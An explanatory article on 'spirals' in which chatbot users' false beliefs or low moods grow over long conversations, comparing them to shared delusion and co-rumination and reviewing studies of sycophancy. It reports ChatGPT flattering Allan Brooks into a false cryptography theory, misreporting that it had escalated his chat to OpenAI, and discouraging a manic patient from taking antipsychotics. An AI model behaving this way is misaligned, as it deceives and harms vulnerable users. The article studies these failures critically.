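# Co-rumination and shared delusion as models for feedback loops between people and chatbots

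## How a chatbot conversation becomes a feedback loop

In a feedback loop between a person and a chatbot, each one's output becomes the other's input, so a change can grow or die away over successive turns. Most such loops are harmless, as when someone asks a question, reads the answer and asks a better question. Since 2025, though, psychiatrists, computer scientists and lawyers have taken an interest in long conversations in which a user's false belief grows stronger or low mood deepens over many turns. Such a conversation, or series of conversations, is commonly called a spiral.

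Nobody has a reliable count of spirals. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). But that estimate includes all users with such signs, whatever the cause. The Human Line, a support group for people who have been through a spiral and for their families, has around 200 members.

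### Allan Brooks, May 2025

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario and one of the group's founders, is unusually well documented. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) covers his story in chronological order, with dated quotations from the chats. Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to help with emails and recipes and, after his marriage ended, in place of a therapist. He had no history of mental illness.

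On the evening of 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages after his first question about pi, ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil". Brooks had doubts from the start. He asked whether he sounded crazy and pointed out that he had never finished high school. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks also sent screenshots to four old friends, who found the new mathematics exciting, so some of the early encouragement came from people.

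Within days ChatGPT had named the theory chronoarithmics. Brooks, who could not program, ran code that ChatGPT wrote for him and trusted its reports of success. By 8 May the conversation had moved to patents and then to cryptography, and soon ChatGPT claimed that the theory had broken the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On 13 May he asked whether the bot was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation, and ChatGPT assured him at length that it was not. Two days later he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others, enclosing disclosure packages that ChatGPT had prepared. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the discovery, and on 17 May it described surveillance by a security agency as "now probable". Brooks started checking the street through his curtains. He was spending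 more than ten hours a day in the chat and barely eating.

Brooks broke out of the loop with the help of a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, but only on his second try. The first time, he described his theory in leading terms, and Gemini answered that if it held, he would be a genius almost without precedent. He passed this on to ChatGPT, which agreed. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that a discovery like this was wrong. Gemini put the chance of its being real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks copied messages between the two chatbots, and by the end he no longer believed in his theory.

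ChatGPT then wrote an apology that included the words "it became a feedback loop, and I didn't break it". The apology is weak evidence of how the model worked, as is anything a chatbot writes about its own workings. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks for weeks, and it was now agreeing with him that it had misled him. In the same exchange, it falsely told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole transcript, asked the company about this, and it confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

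Some of the other evidence comes from one party to a lawsuit. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured every time. It says the episode lasted 21 days and took more than 300 hours, while Milton counts 19 days. It also reproduces results from Adler, who ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on one conversation containing more than 200 ChatGPT messages. The classifiers flagged 86% of the messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations, so these percentages do not describe the whole three weeks. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

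Whether Brooks had a delusion depends on how strictly one defines the word. In psychiatry, a delusion is a firmly held false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Brooks's belief was false, and acting on it did him real harm. But he repeatedly looked for contrary evidence, and he gave up the belief the day he got some. Two other terms matter for spirals that are more about feeling than belief. A mood is an emotional state that lasts for hours or days and colours whatever the person thinks about. Rumination is dwelling alone on one's own distress, its causes and its consequences, without getting closer to a remedy.

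### What goes into each reply

Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software gives the language model the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and the model writes the next reply. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between messages, so it relies on this text, called the context. The context has a maximum length, and in very long conversations the software drops or condenses the oldest parts.

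So anything the chatbot writes becomes part of the input for its later replies. The complaint reproduces a reply from 13 May, when Brooks asked whether the whole thing was role play. ChatGPT answered with a list of his achievements, including that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. Nobody outside the conversation had confirmed this, and the achievement existed only in earlier turns. The user's words also become part of the input. On 19 May Brooks mentioned that his brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT cited his requests for peer review and expert opinion, which he had made because he had doubts, as grounds for thinking him sane.

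The two Gemini checks are consistent with this explanation, since the theory was the same both times but the model was given different text. They are weak evidence, though, because Brooks tried each wording only once, and a chatbot can answer even the same question differently on two occasions.

A new ChatGPT conversation once began with no information from earlier ones. Memory features now save details from past chats and add them to the context of later ones. In April 2025, a few weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI extended the feature so that ChatGPT could draw on far more of a user's history. Milton writes that Brooks was unwittingly "training" ChatGPT. Memory changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged, but the effect for the user may be much the same, because a new conversation begins with convictions from earlier ones already in its context.

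### Why the replies lean towards the user

Context and memory explain how an error can persist, but not why the replies should favour it, since a chatbot could reread a whole conversation and disagree with all of it. Sycophancy explains why. It is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The definition includes that last condition because agreement is often fine. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it goes along with a claim that called for correction, qualification or resistance.

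Personal context makes sycophancy worse. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and tested models with and without it. Stored memory profiles were associated with the largest rises in over-agreement, with a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. A matching user profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone does not seem to be the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fixed the context in advance and scored a single reply, so they measured only one step of a possible feedback loop.

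The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. A developer trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tunes it on example conversations. In many cases, the developer then shows people pairs of replies and asks which they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well with the second model. If people tend to pick the reply that shares their premise, the scoring model can learn to reward agreement, and further training then makes the chatbot agree more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states formally that sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies that the chatbot was already likely to write.

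Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human preferences and found only a weak preference for agreeable replies. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. The collections differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, a case relevant to spirals. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which gathers votes from ordinary users, and slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

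In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at every stage of training and found that, contrary to the usual account, sycophancy was mostly there before preference training began. After training on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These were small models, and their developers prepared the preference data in advance. A company that feeds its users' live ratings into training may get a different result. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. This evidence suggests that training on users' approval can produce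 sycophancy but is not its only cause.

### The loop in two equations

A toy model shows why small differences in mutual influence could matter so much. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to data. Let U be the strength of the user's conviction and B the strength with which the chatbot's text affirms the same belief. At each turn both keep 0.8 of their own last level and add c times the other's:

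next U = 0.8 × U + c × B

next B = 0.8 × B + c × U

If the two start out equal, each turn multiplies both by 0.8 + c. With c = 0.15, the multiplier is 0.95, and conviction fades to 60% of its starting level after 10 turns and to 8% after 50. With c = 0.25, the multiplier is 1.05, and conviction grows to 1.6 times its starting level after 10 turns and to 11 times after 50. The tipping point is c = 0.2, but the first few turns look almost the same just above it as just below it.

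Unequal starting levels soon even out. If the user begins at 1 and the chatbot at 0, with c = 0.25, both stand at roughly 0.8 after ten turns and are rising together, so the later part of a transcript would hardly show who began. The loop does depend on influence running both ways. If the user never takes up anything from the chatbot, the user's conviction shrinks by a fifth each turn, however warmly the chatbot agrees. The chatbot's own level doesn't need to carry over from one turn to the next. Even if it only copies the user's last level, the loop can continue as long as the user treats that echo as support. The tipping point is still 0.2, and with c = 0.25, conviction grows by about 4% a turn instead of 5%.

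Real ratings have a maximum, so a real curve has to flatten. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating that starts at 20 and grows 5% a turn reaches the top after 33 turns. Real users also get news from outside the conversation, which the equations leave out and which was decisive for Brooks. Dohnány et al. use the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for the general idea that user and chatbot each strengthen the other's expression of a false belief, and they support it with their own simulations.

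### Five explanations

Researchers agree that spirals happen but disagree about what they are. Some liken them to folie à deux, or shared delusion, a psychiatric syndrome in which two closely associated people hold the same delusion, usually passed from one to the other. Others liken them to co-rumination, in which two friends discuss a problem at length, focusing on negative feelings more than solutions. A third comparison is to mood contagion, in which an emotional state such as gloom spreads from one person to another. A fourth account isn't modeled on a relationship between two people. According to this account, even a user who reasons perfectly well will be misled if the chatbot's replies are a biased selection of the evidence. Others think the user drives the process and the chatbot mostly echoes them. Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone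 can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious illness.

Brooks had no psychiatric history, so the case does not fit that last view easily, although a person can be vulnerable without ever having had a diagnosis. The explanations differ on whether influence runs in both directions, and on whether chatbot replies change what people believe and feel or only accompany a change already under way. They also differ on whether the change is in belief or mood, and on whether an ordinary user is at risk. The answers matter for how developers test chatbots. A test that scores replies for agreement with false claims might have caught what happened to Brooks, but it would miss a conversation in which every statement is true and the user feels worse after each one.

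## The view that it is a shared delusion

The oldest of these comparisons is to folie à deux, or "madness for two", a psychiatric diagnosis that two French doctors, Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret, described in 1877. Researchers now write about "digital" or "technological" folie à deux, but psychiatrists have never fully agreed on the original diagnosis, and some of their disagreements also apply to chatbots.

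### The human syndrome

*Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021) presents a modern case alongside Lasègue and Falret's three conditions for shared delusion. First, the more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive partner. Second, the two live closely together without outside influence. Third, the delusion is somewhat plausible because it draws on experiences, hopes and fears they share. In this account, the inducer is ill, while the induced person was mentally sound beforehand and soon recovers once the two are apart. Separation could therefore be a test as well as a treatment, since a belief that faded had presumably come from the other person.

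Many pairs did not fit the pattern that Lasègue and Falret had described, and in 1942 the psychiatrist Gralnick distinguished four subtypes. Their pattern became imposed psychosis, in which the induced person doesn't resist the delusion and gives it up after separation. In communicated psychosis, the induced person resists for a long time, then accepts the delusion and keeps it even after separation. Simultaneous psychosis has no inducer because it appears in both people at once, usually after a trigger. In induced psychosis, someone who already has delusions takes on new ones from another person.

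The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, once had a separate entry for shared psychotic disorder. Sharon's *Shared Psychotic Disorder* reports that the fifth edition removed it. That edition keeps only an example in a residual category, about delusional symptoms in the partner of someone with delusional disorder, and the wording still implies a dominant partner who supplies the content of the delusion. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, calls the condition induced delusional disorder. Its subtypes have little clinical significance today, according to Bhutani and Huremovic, but they are useful for thinking about chatbots.

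Two reviews of published cases did most to challenge Lasègue and Falret's account, because both found that the induced people were less healthy than the two men had supposed. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, covered reports from 1942 to 1993. They found that dementia, depression and intellectual disability were common among the induced people, and concluded that the syndrome probably develops in people already disposed to it who share their isolation with a psychotic person. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, continued the work to 2005 and added 42 pairs, all but one of them within a family. Of the 42 induced people, 12 had another psychiatric diagnosis, which for 6 of them was schizophrenia. Arnone and colleagues put the share with another diagnosis at 89% in the earlier review and 29% in their own. The gap is so wide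 that it probably reflects how doctors recorded diagnoses as much as differences between the patients.

Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the inducer may only trigger an illness that the induced person would have developed anyway. The evidence for this is limited. They found no statistically significant difference between inducers and induced people in earlier psychiatric history, but the reports recorded such a history for only 10 inducers and 5 induced people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

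The reviews also cast doubt on separation as a cure. Doctors relied on it alone for only 8 of the 42 induced people, and most received medication. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, likewise write that most patients need several treatments. But treatment records can't settle whether separation is enough, because a doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic straight away never finds out what separation alone would have done.

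A case in which separation fell short is more informative. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes a mother in her seventies and a daughter in her fifties who were treated in Geneva. After the father's death, the two had shut themselves in their flat for ten years, convinced that the people around them meant them harm. The hospital put them on different wards and gave both medication. The mother, whom the doctors identified as the inducer, lost her delusions within a few weeks. The daughter recovered only partly, although on the classical account she should have recovered faster. She also revived her mother's delusions during visits, which the staff then restricted.

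### How the chatbot version is supposed to work

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Mental Health*, gives the fullest account of the chatbot version. It argues that the danger comes from how human biases and chatbot faults interact, and that neither explains spirals alone. Two of the nine authors are psychiatrists who report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

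People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason their way towards comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning). They prefer the company of like-minded people, and they readily attribute intentions and feelings to things that have none. Chatbots are sycophantic, and they can take on whatever character and style the conversation suggests, which Dohnány and colleagues call role-play. They also write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is accurate, and companies increasingly design them to resemble people.

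These tendencies may begin to interact during training, if the raters' confirmation bias carries over into the model. Then, when a user brings the chatbot a worry or an idea, the reply validates it. Users tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, and they take a confident tone as a sign of good grounds, as they would with a person. So the validation feels like independent confirmation from someone knowledgeable and kind. The user writes back with more certainty, the stronger wording enters the context, and the next reply adapts to it.

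A second belief, that the chatbot is a companion, can grow alongside the first. Someone who trusts a companion may check what it writes less carefully and spend less time with people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues concede that the direct evidence for this step is limited. One study they cite used general-knowledge questions and found that users' beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious predicted the shift less well.

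Another chatbot tendency on their list sometimes works against the loop. Chatbots are prone to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and presumably they will abandon a delusional one just as easily. A user who firmly disputed the belief might therefore get the chatbot to drop it. But a person in a spiral is more likely to ask for reassurance, as Allan Brooks did, and a sycophantic model can reassure them without changing its position.

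Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with existing mental health conditions. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a partner who can't reject them. The researchers suspect that subtler versions occur in the general population. They don't know how common these cases are, and they propose a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could report them.

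### A simulation with models on both sides

To see whether such a loop could arise, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a user with a set degree of paranoia. The other played a chatbot and was told to be one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that was merely inquisitive. Each ten-turn conversation opened with the user complaining that colleagues had gone to lunch without them, perhaps on purpose. The researchers ran ten conversations for every pairing of user and chatbot characters, 300 in all, and had another copy of the model rate each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

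The researchers then tested whether one side's paranoia predicted the other's in the following message, controlling for the characters involved, the point reached in the conversation and each side's own earlier paranoia. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. This means, roughly, that when a user's message scored one point higher for paranoia, the chatbot's next message scored 0.45 points higher.

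In the toy equations, whether influence in both directions produces a spiral also depends on how much of its previous level of paranoia each side keeps. With these two coefficients in place of c, each side would have to keep more than about 0.59 of its level for paranoia to grow (1 minus the square root of 0.450 × 0.374). This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model also allows for a general trend over the conversation. Paranoia did rise in the pairing that the paper presents as its example.

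No person took part in the simulation, so it can't show how a person would respond. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that it demonstrates the chatbot's tendency to adapt to a paranoid user. Even that claim needs some qualification, because they told the chatbot what character to play, reasoning that long conversations might plausibly produce such characters. They therefore assumed the drift from ordinary assistant to paranoid companion, which is what needs explaining in a case like Brooks's. Since the analysis accounts for the pairing, the 0.450 does seem to reflect some adaptation within conversations, beyond the assigned character. But one model wrote both sides and also did the scoring, and two copies of a model may pick up each other's phrasing more readily than a person would. Ten turns is also very short compared with Brooks's three weeks.

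### Delusions made together

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes how Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues analyzed 17 cases from press reports. Three themes recurred: people believed that they had received a revelation about the nature of reality, that the AI was sentient or divine, or that they and the chatbot had a romantic bond or some other attachment. The cases showed clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest schizophrenia. Morrin calls the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one".

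Delusions have long featured technology, such as radios that listen in or satellites that spy, but those devices did not converse with the person as chatbots do. In an interview reported by Pharmaceutical Technology, Morrin said that people were now "having delusions with technology" and described the beliefs as co-created. Sim reports for the news site Digit that the published version of the work, in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, has "delusion co-creation" in its title.

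Co-creation is a stronger claim than sycophancy because it means the chatbot contributes material of its own. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) separates the two, and calls replies that extend the user's beliefs with new content "hyperpersonalized generation". A third mechanism, copying the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns, can occur without any intention to validate anything. The paper offers the combination of these three mechanisms as a hypothesis.

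*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a transcript that contains such additions. A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, and he talked at length with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". It suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. But it also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot.

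The cases reported in the press are weaker evidence than clinical records, because journalists choose striking stories and can rarely examine the people in them. In their preprint *Delusions by design?* (2025), Morrin and colleagues say it is unclear whether chatbots can bring about psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability. Arnone and colleagues had much the same doubt about human inducers.

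### Who is the inducer?

In *How AI Chatbot Use Can Cause "Digital Folie à Deux"* (2026), a column on QOSHE, the psychiatrist Joe Pierre compares the human and digital forms. Pierre writes that in the human form, the delusion typically passes from one person, the inducer, to the other. As a trainee, Pierre saw a mother with schizophrenia and her ten-year-old son, both admitted with paranoid delusions. The mother's beliefs came from her inner experiences, while the boy, who had few other social contacts, had believed what she told him. By contrast, Pierre could find no clear inducer in the logs of chatbot users who became delusional, and user and chatbot seemed to build the delusion together.

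One can still try to assign the roles of inducer and induced. In Shah and Morrin's case, the user fits the role of inducer fairly well, because drugs and mania offer a source for the delusion outside the chat. ChatGPT would then resemble the induced person in imposed psychosis, who barely resists and who drops the belief after separation. For ChatGPT, separation would be the start of a new conversation without the old context. Brooks's case looks more like the reverse, since ChatGPT made the grandest claims and he accepted them despite repeated doubts. That resembles communicated psychosis, except that Brooks gave up the belief as soon as he had good contrary evidence. An inducer should also hold the belief before the conversation begins, and ChatGPT did not. Calling the case simultaneous psychosis avoids that difficulty, but the label only means that two people became delusional at the same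 time and doesn't explain how either affected the other.

Pierre's contrast is also a little too simple, because some human pairs influence each other. The Geneva daughter revived the delusions of her mother, who had supposedly given them to her. Bhutani and Huremovic describe a 47-year-old woman and her mother who believed that a hospital room was bugged. The psychiatrists could not tell which of them was the inducer, because control of the conversation and the delusional content shifted between the two during the interviews. Still, these are single cases, and the syndrome is usually described as one person persuading another.

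A feedback loop needs influence in both directions, but in classical folie à deux it usually runs in only one. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect a loop between a person and a chatbot. Evidence for such a loop has to come from their conversations, and researchers have begun to look for it with statistical analyses of real chat logs.

### Isolation and the content of the delusion

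The two forms are most alike in the isolation of the people involved. Silveira and Seeman classed 67.3% of their pairs as socially isolated, though Arnone and colleagues report that review's figure as 84%. In the later review, the figure was 27 of 42. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness, although these don't establish which came first. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled that he "started ignoring all advice" from family, friends and doctors. He still had people close to him, though, and his partner and a friend took him to hospital. Brooks also had friends, and they encouraged him. A user can apparently get into a spiral without the near-total seclusion of the Geneva pair.

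The delusions themselves are less alike. Persecution is the most common theme in human pairs, whereas the three themes in Morrin's cases are revelation, a sentient or divine machine, and love. Dohnány and colleagues simulated workplace paranoia, which is closer to the human syndrome than to most of the press cases. Pierre sees a likeness in that both forms involve delusions more than hallucinations. But Silveira and Seeman found hallucinations common in human pairs, and Arnone and colleagues recorded them in 25 of 42, so the chatbot cases look different on this point.

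### Sharing a belief with something that has none

If a chatbot has no beliefs, it is hard to see how anyone could share a delusion with it. Dohnány and colleagues reply that they make no strong claims about sentience or about what goes on inside the model. They use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's capacity to play the part of someone who has beliefs. This is a good answer when the subject is a feedback loop, because the user reacts to the text and the next reply depends on the text, whatever happens inside the model.

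It is less convincing as a defence of the diagnosis. An induced person keeps the delusion and acts on it when the inducer is elsewhere. The chatbot's part lasts only as long as the context that supports it, and the user can end it with a new instruction. So the user and the chatbot both produce delusional text, but only the user has a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet distorted and amplified versions of their own interpretations.

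Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, try to save the comparison by changing what the user and the chatbot share, which in their view is the form of a relationship. The chatbot's language implies someone who remembers and understands, but no such person exists, a conflict they call ontological dissonance. For a lonely or distressed user, leaving feels like breaking off a relationship, while staying requires overlooking what the chatbot is. Some users resolve this tension by deciding that someone is there, whom the company is holding back or silencing. Brosnahan and Lipińska think this explains why disclaimers often fail, since such a user can take a disclaimer as a sign of the silencing.

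Their argument is philosophical, and they assume that current chatbots aren't conscious. The argument fits the users who fell in love with a chatbot or thought it divine. It fits Brooks less well, since his false belief was about mathematics and cryptography. If the illusion of a relationship were the main cause, one would expect users who think a chatbot is conscious to be the most easily swayed, but the general-knowledge study that Dohnány and colleagues cite did not find that. The study is only weak evidence against the argument, though, because answering general-knowledge questions is very different from having a delusion.

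### What would separation mean?

When two people share a delusion, doctors separate them. The equivalent for a chatbot user is to stop using the chatbot, and Shah and Morrin's patient did so under a hospital care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks his grandiose ideas had diminished and his insight had improved. But the hospital had also started him on olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and restored his sleep, and he was no longer taking drugs. Later, in a private clinic, he refused the olanzapine and kept improving. Continued medication is therefore a less likely explanation for his recovery, but the case doesn't separate the effect of leaving ChatGPT from the effects of time and abstinence.

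A relapse is no easier to interpret. *You're Not Crazy* describes a patient who became psychotic again after she went on using chatbots intensively, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants. To measure the effect of separation, researchers would have to take away the chatbot and change nothing else, which doctors can hardly do with someone who is acutely ill.

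Chatbots also allow a kind of separation that human pairs do not, because the user can put the same question to a different chatbot, as Brooks did with Gemini. After his recovery, Shah and Morrin's patient gave one of his old prompts to a different language model, which advised him to speak to a doctor. This can't show that he would have followed the same advice during the episode, when he was ignoring similar advice from his doctors.

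## The view that it is co-rumination

After weeks of talking to a chatbot, a user can be more miserable without believing anything false. Shared delusion can't explain such a case, so some researchers compare it to co-rumination, a habit that the psychologist Amanda Rose described in 2002 in young people's friendships. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* gives the example of friends who keep analyzing a girl's fight with her boyfriend, or a snub such as not being invited to a party. The missed lunch in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation is a similar grievance.

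### What the questionnaire measures

Rose's concept combines self-disclosure, which tends to bring friends closer, with rumination, which tends to go with depression. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* (Bastin, Mezulis and colleagues, 2021) describes the questionnaire she designed to measure it. Young people rate 27 statements about how they talk with their closest friend of the same gender, from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true). Five of the nine areas covered are how often the friends discuss problems, whether they do this instead of other things, whether they return to the same problem, whether the respondent encourages the friend to talk about problems, and whether the friend encourages the respondent. The other four are speculation about a problem's causes, about its consequences and about the parts the friends don't understand, and how much they focus on negative feelings.

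None of the nine areas covers finding a solution, so friends who analyse a problem usefully can score as high as friends who only keep repeating it. Some researchers therefore separate co-brooding, which is passive and repetitive, from co-reflection, which aims at understanding. Earlier studies linked co-brooding to more depressive symptoms and co-reflection to fewer, according to *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* (van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues, 2025).

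### Closer friends, more symptoms

Co-rumination tends to accompany both closer friendships and more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils, aged 14 on average, which classmates they discussed problems with and how they talked with each one. Pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on co-rumination scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on friendship closeness and satisfaction, and 0.22 higher on symptoms of depression and anxiety. These effects are small, and co-rumination accounted for about 5% of the variation in symptoms.

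Pupils who confided in more classmates also had better friendships, but they had slightly fewer symptoms (a standardised effect of −0.12). So feeling worse was associated with talking about problems repetitively and gloomily, not with talking about them in itself. However, the pupils reported everything at the same time, and unhappy pupils may simply have more problems to discuss.

Studies that follow young people over time can better show whether co-rumination or distress comes first. Van der Mey-Baijens and colleagues (2025) cite one such study, by Rose and colleagues (2007), for the finding that the negative emotional effects were greater for girls. They also note that longitudinal research suggests that co-rumination and distress each lead to more of the other. But one study that measured adolescents three times over six months found that co-rumination and depressive symptoms were associated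 at each point, but neither predicted the other later.

The sex difference is also uncertain. In a meta-analysis of 38 studies of people aged 12 to 22, Spendelow and colleagues found that girls co-ruminate more than boys and that co-rumination is associated with more symptoms. But neither the Finnish nor the Dutch study found that co-rumination was linked to more distress in girls than in boys. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found no link between gender and co-rumination in a representative sample of British adults. A chatbot test that simulated only teenage girls would therefore leave out many people who might be at risk.

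Among studies of friends, the work of Schwartz-Mette and Rose comes closest to describing a feedback loop. They found that co-rumination mediates the spread of depressive and anxious symptoms between friends. A distressed adolescent tends to co-ruminate more, and the friend who takes part then develops more symptoms too. Friends may also be alike in mood because unhappy adolescents seek each other out. Van der Mey-Baijens, Buil and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence*, cite evidence for both processes.

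### Some adolescents benefit

Tilton-Weaver and Rose looked for subgroups among adolescents who co-ruminate a lot. They found one group with strong support from friends and more depressive symptoms, and another with similarly strong support but fewer symptoms. So although co-rumination is linked to more depressive symptoms on average, some adolescents seem to co-ruminate without harm.

The most interesting exception for the comparison with chatbots involves friends who knew each other only online. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017) followed 526 Swedish adolescents for 16 months. Social anxiety predicted later depressive symptoms, but among the more anxious, co-rumination with an online friend weakened that link. Van Zalk and Tillfors had expected this, since a socially anxious teenager may have few other people to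 confide in and may find it easier to confide in writing. A chatbot offers the same ease. But the online friends could confide in return, and the study doesn't show whether one-sided confiding would help.

Co-rumination may also cancel out the benefits of a friend's support. In 2025, van der Mey-Baijens and colleagues studied 187 Dutch adolescents and found that support from a best friend was associated with fewer depressive symptoms and less stress, but only when co-rumination was below or barely above average. They also found that support was associated with more stress at very high levels of co-rumination. That result deserves little weight, because the association begins 3.73 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest possible score on their scale of 0 to 4 is only about 2.4 standard deviations above it. The loss of benefit at moderate levels is better supported for stress than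 for depression, because the result for depression was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for when each adolescent had answered.

### Simulated therapy for alcohol problems

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, used the idea of co-rumination to explain what went wrong in simulated therapy. They wrote 15 patient personas with alcohol problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro play them. After each message from the "therapist", the simulated patient updated ten ratings, including one for hopelessness, and gave a reason for any change. Between weekly sessions, a model wrote an account of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened.

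The patients faced six conditions. The first two used ChatGPT, one with almost no instructions and the other with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The third used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same detailed instructions. The fourth used a popular "Psychologist" character on the chatbot platform Character.AI. In the fifth, patients read an official self-help booklet in portions. The sixth used a deliberately cruel chatbot to check that the method could detect bad therapy, and every patient left it after one session.

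Steenstra and colleagues planned 720 sessions but completed only 369, because simulated patients who dropped out or died by suicide had no further sessions. A judge model flagged moments of "severe psychological decompensation", meaning the patient had lost touch with reality or become severely detached from themselves. The table gives these breakdowns alongside all adverse outcomes between sessions, including relapse, isolation and dropping out.

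| Condition | Breakdowns | All adverse outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 13 | 268 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 12 | 362 |
| ChatGPT with minimal instructions | 7 | 217 |
| Self-help booklet | 4 | 489 |
| Gemini with therapy instructions | 2 | 262 |

Steenstra and colleagues then did what they call a rapid thematic analysis of the flagged transcripts and concluded that co-rumination was the main driver of the breakdowns. They describe three stages in the Character.AI transcripts. First, the chatbot took up the patient's metaphor for depression and argued about its details, until the patient no longer spoke as a person. Next, it accepted the premise that the patient's mind existed to produce suffering, and reasoned from there. Finally, it stopped offering other ways to see things and agreed with the patient's self-contempt.

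The counts give this explanation only partial support. A booklet can't co-ruminate, yet four breakdowns occurred among patients who read one, so some breakdowns probably came from the simulated patients themselves. Character.AI had significantly more breakdowns than the booklet or Gemini, but neither version of ChatGPT differed significantly from Character.AI. The thematic analysis covered only transcripts that ended in a breakdown. Showing that co-rumination was the cause would also require knowing how common it was in sessions that went well.

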